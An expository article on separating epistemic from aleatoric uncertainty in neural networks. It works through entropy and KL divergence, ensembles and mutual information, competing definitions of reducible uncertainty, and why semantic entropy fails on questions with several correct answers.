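# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in trained neural networks

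## Why an imitator needs to know the source of its uncertainty

A neural network that predicts what a person will do next usually outputs probabilities, which can be spread out for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the person's responses, and it remains even for someone who knows the exact odds of each response. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those odds, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Suppose a person chooses between options A and B. If the person picks at random each time, the best possible prediction is 50/50. If the person always picks the same option, but the network has never seen which, the prediction is also 50/50. Asking which option the person picks would let the network predict every later choice in the second case, but it would waste a random chooser's time because the answer has no bearing on their next choice.

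The network in this example is an imitator, a model trained to reproduce the distribution of a person's responses or actions, and the person is its demonstrator. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about how the coin will land, but a dictionary can resolve their uncertainty about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to a system that has to decide immediately, because it must act on the same 50/50 odds either way. The source begins to matter once the system can decline to answer, wait, or gather more information. An imitator can gather more information if it is able to ask its demonstrator for help, though each question takes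 the demonstrator some effort.

Demonstrators may vary their choices on purpose. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an employee of an expensive travel agency who picks the kind of restaurant that fussy clients will visit. Many clients want a different style from night to night, so she varies her picks by intuition and could not write down the odds she uses. An imitator that took over part of her work would have to vary its picks too. It should ask her when it has not yet worked out her odds for a client. Once it knows those odds, it gains nothing by asking, even if several restaurants are plausible.

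Language models face both kinds of uncertainty. *Learning to vary* (2025) contrasts ordinary next-word prediction, where people continue the same text in different ways, with a prompt about the first country to invade Poland in the Second World War, where there is no plausible variation to reproduce. Other requests mix the two. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that gives a low probability to the reply "That is 7" when a user asks about digit 5641 of π. The model may not have learned the digit, or it may have learned it and give that reply a low probability only because people could word a correct reply in many other ways, such as by saying that the digit is odd. In robotics, demonstrators may solve a task in several valid ways. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) classes the resulting spread of actions as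 aleatoric, and uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation as epistemic.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the log-loss

Let p* denote the true distribution of the demonstrator's responses to an input, and p the distribution that the network predicts. Over A and B, p* is (0.5, 0.5) for the person who picks at random and (1, 0) for the person who always picks A. The demonstrator can also be a group. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a drawing that some people might call a rabbit and others a duck, and there p* is the share of people who would give each label. The network receives only responses drawn from p*, usually one per input.

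Training commonly scores the network by its log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that p gave to the response that occurred. A response with a predicted probability of 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.693, and one at 0.01 costs about 4.6. The unit is the nat. The average log-loss over responses drawn from p* has the name cross-entropy:

CE(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y)

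The sum runs over the possible responses y. Adding and subtracting ln p*(y) inside it splits the cross-entropy in two:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* || p)

The entropy, H(p*), equals −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y). It is the loss that would remain if the network predicted p* exactly, so it depends on the demonstrator and not on the network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p* || p), equals Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)]. It is the extra loss from predicting p instead of p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) call the entropy the aleatoric part and the KL divergence the epistemic part. They assume the network is flexible enough to represent p*, so training could in principle remove the mismatch. Researchers dispute, however, which uncertainty should count as reducible.

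Suppose the prediction is p = (0.5, 0.5). For the random chooser, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats, and the KL divergence is zero because the prediction is exactly right. For the person who always picks A, the entropy is zero (0 ln 0 counts as 0), and the KL divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats. For someone who picks A nine times in ten, both quantities are between 0 and 0.693 nats.

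| Demonstrator | p* over (A, B) | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Picks A nine times in ten | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Always picks A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The totals agree because a 50/50 prediction has a loss of 0.693 whichever option comes up, so the average loss doesn't depend on the person's habits. More generally, as Johnson and colleagues point out, we can tell from the cross-entropy that a network is improving, but we generally don't know the entropy of p*, so we can't tell how much improvement is left. If the loss stops falling at 0.693, the person's choices may be random, in which case no further improvement is possible, or they may be fully predictable, in which case the loss could still fall to zero.

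A more sophisticated calculation on p does not help either, because any score computed from p alone, including entropy, is the same whatever the true distribution p* is. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction p over K options, the KL divergence of p from p* could be zero, if p* equals p, or at least ln K, if p* puts all its probability on the option p rates least likely. The second bound holds because p gives that option a probability of at most 1/K. With two options, ln K is 0.693, which is the divergence in the case of the person who always picks A.

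### What calibration leaves open

Calibration is a common check on a network's probabilities. A network is first-order calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match the observed frequencies. For example, among all the inputs for which it assigns A a probability of 50%, A must occur half the time. A network that assigned A a probability of 90% on those same inputs would fail the check.

Suppose a hundred people each pick A or B at random, while in a second group of a hundred, fifty always pick A and fifty always pick B. A network that predicts 50/50 for everyone is calibrated on both groups. But for each person in the second group, its prediction is off by 50 percentage points, the largest error a 50/50 prediction can have.

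Johnson and colleagues point out that a calibrated network may ignore part of its input. Calibration requires only that the predicted probability p equal the average of the true probability p* over all the inputs that the network lumps together. Their example is a predictor that gives heads 50%, either because the coin is fair or because the predictor cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a model assigns a 50% probability that the bone in an X-ray will need a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may be clear but the model cannot tell scans that plainly call for a cast from scans that plainly do not. If half of all the scans given 50% turn out to need casts, the model is calibrated in both cases, but more training would help only in the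 second.

### Keeping several models in play

A single p cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so many methods keep several candidates for p* at once. In the Bayesian version, the imitator starts with a weight on each possible model of the demonstrator. After each response, it multiplies each weight by the probability that model had given to the response, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The resulting weights are its posterior, a distribution over the models given the data. Cohen and colleagues design an imitator that maintains such a posterior and defers to the demonstrator more often when the plausible models disagree.

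The posterior over models can distinguish states of uncertainty that produce the same prediction. Suppose an imitator starts with three models of a person, "always A", "always B" and "picks at random", each with a weight of one third. Its prediction for A, averaged over the models, is 0.5. The person then picks A, which rules out "always B". The weight on "always A" rises to two thirds, "picks at random" stays at one third, and the prediction for A rises to 0.83. Next the person picks B, which rules out "always A". The random model now holds all the weight, and the prediction for A returns to 0.5. This is the same prediction as at the start, when the weight was split evenly across three models.

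Calculating an exact posterior over the parameters of a large neural network is prohibitively expensive. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same task, and Osband and colleagues describe its members as statistically plausible networks that together approximate a posterior. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and the standard way to measure how far the members differ is mutual information:

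mutual information = H(average prediction) − average H(member prediction)

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the amount by which uncertainty about the response would fall if one learned which parameters were right. If two ensemble members both predict (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 0.693. The mutual information is therefore 0, and learning which member is right would tell you nothing about the next choice. If instead one member predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5) with an entropy of 0.693, but each member's prediction has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.693. The same formula works for a posterior, with each model weighted by its posterior probability. In the three-model example, the mutual information starts at 0.462, falls to 0.220 after the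 person picks A, and reaches 0 after the person picks B.

The formula compares whole distributions, and a system that compares single choices drawn from them can mistake aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) identifies this problem in robots that ask for help when the actions of several trained policies vary too much. In its example, a route passes around a circle either clockwise or counter-clockwise, and the demonstrations include both. At the fork, some policies go one way and some the other, so the variance is high and the robot calls for a human, even though the demonstrations cover the fork. In terms of A and B, two members at (0.5, 0.5) have a mutual information of zero, but if each draws one option, the options will differ half the time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes another robot system, ThriftyDAgger, that treats disagreement in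 an ensemble as a sign of an unfamiliar situation, so the quality of its requests for help depends on the quality of that estimate.

Even when a system calculates it properly, mutual information measures the spread among the models, while the KL divergence measures the actual error of the prediction. The true distribution p* does not appear anywhere in the formula for mutual information, so the two can come apart in either direction:

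| Demonstrator | Members' predictions | KL divergence of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | Both (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always picks A | Both (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always picks A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data, and shows that the estimate can be far off. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information is closer to a measure of conflict among hypotheses than of ignorance.

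Both mismatches in the table would mislead an imitator that asked for help whenever mutual information was high. If the person chose at random and the two members predicted (1, 0) and (0, 1), the imitator would ask, get the answer "A", discard the member that predicted B, and then predict A with certainty, even though the person picks B half the time. If the person always picked A and both members were stuck at (0.5, 0.5), the imitator would never ask.

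## Which uncertainty counts as reducible

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it can be reduced, but they disagree about which changes to the data or model should count. More responses from the demonstrator would remove one part of the uncertainty, a fuller record of each situation would remove another, and a larger network might remove a third.

### Five definitions

Let x be the input the imitator sees and y the response. Then p*(y|x) is the true distribution of responses to that input, and p(y|x) is the predicted distribution.

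One definition equates epistemic uncertainty with the spread of the posterior over the network's parameters. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out that different parameters can produce the same predictions, so the parameters may be very uncertain even when the prediction is not. The most widely used definition instead uses mutual information to measure how much the predictions differ across parameter values.

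Another definition measures reducible uncertainty as the distance of the prediction from the true distribution, KL(p* || p). *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also uses distance from the true distribution, and criticises an earlier formula that counts the entropy of the network's own prediction as aleatoric. Retraining with another random seed changes that entropy, even though the variability of the data stays the same. If a badly trained network predicted 50/50 for someone who always picks A, the formula would give a high aleatoric uncertainty when the true value is zero.

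Epistemic uncertainty can also mean whatever more data would remove:

reducible part = entropy of the prediction now − expected entropy after unlimited further data

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that reducible uncertainty has a definite value only after someone has chosen a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data. Log-loss gives entropy as the measure of uncertainty, as here, and squared error gives variance.

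If the imitator doesn't currently see z, one can instead ask how much the entropy of the response would fall if z were added to the input. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in this way, even though people often call it irreducible.

The last definition counts uncertainty as reducible if a larger model would remove it. Suppose a person picks A when exactly one of two lights is on, and all four combinations of lights are equally common. A model that adds up a separate effect for each light can do no better than 50/50, however many choices it is trained on, but a network with a hidden layer can learn the rule. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the gap between the truth and the best model in the class model uncertainty, and the gap between that best model and the trained one approximation uncertainty, and they count both as epistemic. For large neural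 networks, they expect model uncertainty to almost vanish, while approximation uncertainty stays high if data are sparse.

### Three test cases

The table applies the definitions to three cases, in each of which the imitator predicts 50/50:

- A coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the imitator starts out considering every bias equally likely.
- A coin is fair and the imitator knows it, but the exact physical state at release would predict each toss.
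- A person picks A on rainy days and B on dry days. It rains half the time, and the imitator has learned that A comes up half the time, but it cannot see the weather.

| Epistemic uncertainty as (in nats) | Coin of unknown bias | Toss that physics could predict | Person who follows the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the posterior (mutual information) | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from p*(y\|x) | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
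| What more data would remove | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| What more input features would remove | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| What a larger model would remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the physical toss and the weather, only the definition based on input features counts any of the uncertainty as epistemic, and it counts all of it. The literature is split the same way over coin tosses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) holds that no additional context or training data would improve on 50% for a fair coin. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues, in effect, that full knowledge of the coin's physical state would, making the uncertainty epistemic. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, sees no paradox in such disagreements, because researchers in some fields think of collecting more data with the same experimental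 design and those in others think of collecting different types of data. Some uncertainty may still be irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes randomness that is irreducible only relative to a chosen model from randomness built into the physical theory itself, which no richer model would resolve.

The definitions can give different values even without hidden features. If the coin of unknown bias happens to be fair, the mutual information is still 0.193 nats, but the prediction is already right and more data would remove no uncertainty. If an imitator gives A a probability of 90% for someone who chooses at random, its distance from the truth is 0.511 nats. More data would correct the prediction but raise its entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, so the amount of uncertainty removed would be negative.

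In the example of the person who follows the weather, the "true distribution" p* depends on whose information we use. Given only what the imitator sees, p* is (0.5, 0.5), and the imitator's prediction matches it exactly. Given what the person sees, p* is (1, 0) on a rainy day, and the same prediction is 0.693 nats away from it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that giving a model more features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn. For example, an imitator that starts to see the weather has to learn what the person does in each kind of weather.

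### The argument against two categories

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue from four premises that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is unsound, and especially unhelpful for language-model agents that talk with users.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in the simplest setting. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the plausible models, it is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. If it depends on how many models remain plausible, as in axioms proposed by Wimmer and colleagues, it is close to zero. For a learner that considers every bias equally likely, the disagreement is only 0.193 nats, but the set of plausible models is as large as it can be, so the two definitions rank the learners in opposite order. Other researchers use the density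 of training data near the input, so their answer for either learner would depend on how much data it saw there.

The definition of aleatoric uncertainty is also ambiguous. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line would remove it, and others call it epistemic because a curve would. Many methods calculate epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the aleatoric part, so this choice changes both numbers.

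For the next premise, Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, across methods that included ensembles. Approximation errors might explain these correlations, but there is also a theoretical difficulty, because when the distribution of responses is unknown, their variability is unknown too.

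Finally, Kirchhof and colleagues argue that which uncertainties are reducible in a conversation is ultimately subjective. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The text does not determine the answer, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means, so it also looks epistemic. One could object that the user's reply changes the input and so creates a new prediction problem. Kirchhof and colleagues answer that the set of possible inputs, all strings of text, stays the same. They still consider the two terms useful for conveying a rough intention and for choosing training data, provided that researchers define them each time.

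The standard reply comes from engineering. In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote their view that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". For machine learning, Hüllermeier and Waegeman take this to mean fixing the possible inputs and outputs, the model class and the process that generates the data. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the same paper to support their own position, since labels that depend on the modeller's plans do not describe a division in nature. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) also treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining.

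A boundary that depends on a decision need not be arbitrary, though. Once someone has decided that an imitator sees only the date and can collect only further choices, whether those choices would improve its predictions is a matter of fact. Similarly, the straight line's error is reducible if the model class can change and irreducible otherwise. The chatbot's uncertainty can be classified in the same way, as long as one specifies whether the available data include answers to its questions.

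The reply doesn't resolve the two-model coin example, because Kirchhof and colleagues had already fixed its inputs, outputs and model class. In that example, one also has to specify what the uncertainty value is for. If the aim is to predict later tosses with a low log-loss, a single toss would remove all the uncertainty, so the full 0.693 nats is reducible and the number of surviving models is irrelevant. The reply also doesn't help with the correlated estimates, because a well-defined quantity can still be very hard to estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* itself recommends giving less weight to the infinite-data split in practice and estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data instead.

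### Proposals for more categories

Several proposals for language models replace the two categories with a list of sources of uncertainty, in the hope that each source will point to a remedy. Kirchhof and colleagues want to treat underspecification separately, where the user has left out the task or some of the context. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries were ambiguous in this way. Training on more facts would not help with such questions, because only the user has the missing information. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post that makes much the same argument, also suggests choosing an uncertainty measure for each task, since the best measure for detecting wrong answers may not be the best for deciding when to abstain.

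Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty. If the model lacks knowledge, it should abstain or look the answer up. If the input is ambiguous, it should ask the user to clarify. If a clear question has several correct answers, such as a request to name one faction in the English Civil War, it can confidently give any of them. They wrote 539 questions in three versions, one for each source, and tested how well 16 existing methods ranked answers for rejection, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best method scored 0.644 on questions with a single correct answer and 0.392 on the versions with several, and all 16 did worse on the latter. Separating the sources reveals this weakness, but a system would still need a way to identify which source is present.

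Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, try to measure three sources of uncertainty separately. They rephrase the question to detect input ambiguity, compare five fine-tuned copies of the model to detect knowledge gaps, and sample repeatedly from one model to detect randomness in how it generates text. The remedies are, respectively, to ask for clarification, retrieve information, and change the sampling method. On trivia questions, the knowledge score predicted wrong answers no better than chance for either model tested (0.499 and 0.498, where chance is 0.5). The ambiguity score did better, at 0.705 and 0.761, but it may not measure ambiguity, because a faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is still ambiguous, and a model that is guessing may also change its answer when the wording changes. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources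 overlap and do not add up to a total.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, divide uncertainty by stage of generation: the input, the parameters, the probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one), and the procedure that picks tokens from those probabilities. The first two affect the others. This division helps a developer see which stage a method examines, but it doesn't determine what is reducible, since spread-out token probabilities can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, which is not specific to language models, keeps the aleatoric and epistemic categories and adds ontological uncertainty, which covers the possibility that the analysis has left out something that matters, as when an imitator has never considered the weather.

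### The definition an imitator needs

For an imitator that can ask questions, reducible uncertainty should be defined as the expected fall in its log-loss on the demonstrator's later responses once those questions are answered. This amount depends on the inputs the imitator can see or look up, the model it has, and the questions it can ask. Any fall in the expected log-loss is a fall in the KL divergence, so the definition covers the part of the epistemic uncertainty that answers can remove.

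The choice between log-loss and the entropy of the prediction matters for the imitator that gives A a probability of 90% when the chooser is random. Answers would raise the entropy of its prediction but cut its expected log-loss by up to 0.511 nats, so it should ask. In the two-light example, a model that can only add up separate effects would gain nothing from more answers. Its predictions would still be wrong, and its developer would need to replace the model.

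Whether the imitator can reduce its uncertainty about the person who follows the weather depends on what it can ask and look up. If it can only ask "A or B?", each answer resolves only that day's choice, so an imitator that counted every hidden feature as epistemic would keep asking every day. If it can look up the weather, the weather should count as an input, and the imitator has yet to learn the person's habit. Asking the person what the choice depends on could then remove 0.693 nats of uncertainty from every later prediction.

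## Why varied answers do not show ignorance

Many standard uncertainty scores for language models treat variation in a model's answers as a sign of ignorance. This is the easiest sign to check for. A model picks its words at random from its predicted probabilities, so one can ask it the same question many times and see whether the answers change.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known of these scores, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They draw several answers from one model and group those that mean the same thing into semantic classes, even if the wording differs. Two answers go in the same class if a smaller language model classifies each as following from the other, given the question. They then add up the probabilities within each class and compute the entropy over the classes. When they labelled 300 answers by hand, they found that the smaller model's classifications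 were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy would not change, but the semantic entropy would fall to 0.33 nats, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing and together have 90% of the probability.

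Semantic entropy therefore excludes differences in wording but still includes every difference in meaning, whatever the cause. Kuhn and colleagues did not claim to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which they considered hard to estimate for very large models. Researchers have since interpreted the score in different ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treat it as a symptom of ignorance and use it to catch "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes the same quantity as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that would remain even without ignorance.

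### When only one answer is right

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Tomov and colleagues explain why scores of this kind do well on the usual tests. Most test questions have a single right answer. For these questions, the true distribution p* puts all its probability on that answer, and a prediction's "error", defined here as its KL divergence from p*, reduces to −ln p(right answer).

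When a question has one right answer, a prediction with high entropy must have a high error, because it cannot give any answer, including the right one, a very high probability. With two options, for example, an entropy of at least 0.5 nats means neither option has a probability above 0.80, so the error is at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats.

Low entropy makes a low error likely without guaranteeing it. If the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The error is then at most 0.105 nats if the top answer is right and at least 2.303 if it is wrong. Nothing in the prediction rules out the second possibility, but a model with a low average loss cannot make such costly mistakes often. If the average loss is 0.2 nats, at most 0.2/2.303, or 8.7%, of all predictions can be both this confident and wrong. If 80% of predictions have low entropy, at least 89% of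 those must have a low error. The general bound is:

Pr(error ≤ −ln γ, given entropy ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(entropy ≤ δ)]

Here δ is the entropy threshold (at most ln 2), γ is the lowest probability the top answer can have at that threshold, and L is the average loss. The bound is useful only for a model that is often confident and usually right.

### When several answers are right

Tomov and colleagues compare two medical questions. The first asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, and only insulin is right. The second asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and several drugs are right. On the second question, a model that spreads its probability over the drugs in the right proportions has high entropy and no error, while a model that always names the same drug has low entropy and a large error. High entropy therefore does not imply a large error when several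 answers are right, and low entropy does not imply a small one, although both implications hold when there is a single right answer.

A better formula could not determine the error from the prediction alone, because the same prediction over K answers can have an error of zero or of at least ln K. Tomov and colleagues state this result as Proposition 3.3. Suppose a model gives three drugs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the true distribution p* matches the prediction, the error is zero. If p* puts all its probability on the third drug, the error is −ln 0.2, or 1.609 nats. The lowest of three probabilities is at most 1/3, so the error is at least ln 3, or 1.099 nats, whenever p* puts all its probability on the answer with the lowest predicted probability.

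The proof applies to semantic entropy, the probability of the top answer, the number of semantic classes and any other quantity calculated from the predicted distribution. It assumes that p* can be any distribution. If we know that each question has exactly one right answer, the link between entropy and error returns. The link would reverse if we knew that each question had many equally common answers, because a low-entropy prediction would then have to be wrong. We rarely know in advance how much the right answers vary.

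Ensembles can fail too, as when two members each assigned probability 1 to a different option and the person chose at random. Tomov and colleagues' counterexample extends this to any number of answers. For example, three networks might be asked for one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen). If each assigns probability 1 to a different component, their mutual information is as high as it can be, but their average prediction is exactly right if people name the three equally often.

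### Scores with and without ambiguity

To measure how much this matters on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed to know p* for questions with several right answers. They started with two existing datasets: *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), which contains 2,042 clear questions with more than one right answer, and AmbigQA, which contains questions that people can read in different ways. Tomov and colleagues reworded the questions to ask for one answer each, then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the right answers. A language model checked whether each passage actually stated the fact.

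For the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 35%, 36% and 28%. For a question that asks for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553.

Tomov and colleagues tested three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each had a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow requests. They estimated each model's p from 30 sampled answers per question. The table gives the range of results over the six models. Each number is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger error, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

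| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Variation weighted by similarity of meaning | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear probe of internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
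| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble performs best, or close to it, when a question has one right answer, but falls to chance on MAQA*. It combines models from three different companies instead of the usual copies of one network, so this result may not carry over to ensembles trained for the purpose. The probes are a stronger test in one respect, because Tomov and colleagues trained them on the true errors, yet the probes still did little better than the other methods. Iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on MAQA*.

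Results on AmbigQA* are somewhat better than on MAQA*, and too good to call near-random. When Tomov and colleagues asked only whether the error was above or below ln 1.5, semantic entropy scored 0.78 on AmbigQA* and 0.54 on MAQA* for the base version of Gemma 3 12B. They attribute the difference to the many AmbigQA* questions where one answer accounts for nearly all the mentions, which makes these questions similar to single-answer ones.

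More worryingly, as the Gemma 3 models grow from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy improves from 0.78 to 0.93 on questions with one right answer but falls from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*, where questions have several. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their variation reflects ignorance, while larger models know more of the answers, so their variation is more likely to be legitimate. If so, semantic entropy becomes less informative on questions with several right answers as models improve.

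### Whether mention counts are a fair ground truth

The weak point of these experiments is that they infer answer probabilities from Wikipedia passages. Tomov and colleagues defend this by arguing that an ideal model trained on unlimited text would converge to the frequencies in that text. Counts from two other large collections of text gave similar distributions, and models had smaller errors on facts with more mentions. But Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as data grow.

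Passage counts are also a poor target for a model meant to imitate people, because they measure how often encyclopedia editors connect oxygen with the fire triangle, and those editors are not answering the question. A person asked to name one component may say "oxygen" far more or less than 28% of the time. Repeated human answers to the same input, such as the image labels in the CIFAR-10H dataset, would be closer to what the model has to learn.

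The error measure also penalises answers that most users would accept. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire triangle question is always correct, but it has an error of about 1.9 nats because Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that a model never produces. This penalty is reasonable if the model is meant to reproduce the variation in people's answers, but odd if it only has to answer correctly.

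This difference helps to explain why Yang and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from the original MAQA questions. They asked models to list all the right answers at once and tested whether uncertainty scores could predict how many of the listed answers were correct. For Qwen1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the first token of each answer scored 71.75 on single-answer factual questions and 64.35 on those with several answers, where 50 is chance. For Mistral, another model of that size, it scored 69.03 and 68.69. Asking for the whole list reduces the need to divide probability among right answers, and the model's probabilities don't have to match a reference set of frequencies. Their results show that entropy can still help to find false answers, which is compatible with its failure to find wrong distributions.

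Noise in the counts could also account for part of the drop. If the estimated p* were badly wrong, even a perfect uncertainty score would appear no better than chance. When Tomov and colleagues treated the counts as uncertain, scores fell further, from 0.55 to as low as 0.50 for semantic entropy on MAQA*. They take this as support for their finding, but adding uncertainty to the ground truth would tend to lower the scores whether or not the finding is correct. The direction of the drop is therefore more certain than its size. The proof of Proposition 3.3 doesn't use the counts, so noise in them doesn't affect it.

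### Why people's answers vary

When an imitator learns from people, p* can have a wide spread for several reasons. Suppose the doctors at a clinic, seeing patients with identical records, prescribe one drug 70% of the time and another 30%. Seven out of ten doctors may always prescribe the first drug, and the rest always the second. Each doctor may be inconsistent, prescribing the first drug on some days and the second on others. Or they may all consider both drugs acceptable and see no reason to stick to one. In each case, the correct prediction is 70/30, with an entropy of 0.611 nats.

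The reason for the variation determines what the imitator could gain by asking a question. If the doctors differ, learning who is on duty and what that doctor usually prescribes would reduce the entropy to zero. If each doctor is inconsistent to the same degree, neither the doctor's name nor yesterday's answer would help predict today's. If both drugs are acceptable, the imitator could prescribe the first one every time without harming anyone, although it would no longer reproduce the doctors' behaviour. In other jobs, such as the travel agent's, the variation has a purpose and the imitator has to reproduce it.

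The imitator's developers can't distinguish these explanations from one anonymous answer per patient. They would have to record who gave each answer and sometimes show the same doctor the same case again. They would also need to ask the doctors whether they considered the other drug acceptable, since a doctor who changes answers could be either indifferent between the drugs or inconsistent.

### Why uniform answers are no better a guide

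Varied answers don't show ignorance, and uniform answers may not show knowledge either. Goloburda and colleagues found both problems in their three versions of each question. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, each answer gets a probability of 1/N, so a score based on the answer's probability gives an uncertainty of ln N. That is 1.099 nats for three answers and 2.303 for ten, even though the model's knowledge has no gap. Goloburda and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' finding that the probability of the top answer falls as the number of right answers grows, while the total for all right answers stays about the same. The total would be a better sign of knowledge, but calculating it requires a list of the right answers.

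For the ambiguous version, Goloburda and colleagues removed a detail needed to answer the question. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. An imitator that asked for help only when its answers varied would not ask about these questions, even though a brief clarification from the user would have been enough to answer them.

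Tomov and colleagues observed something similar in instruct models, whose entropy fell to nearly zero on most questions, including those with several right answers. These models had larger average errors than the base versions because they no longer represented the spread of answers. Further training of this kind can thus make a model's answers more uniform while making it less accurate at imitation.

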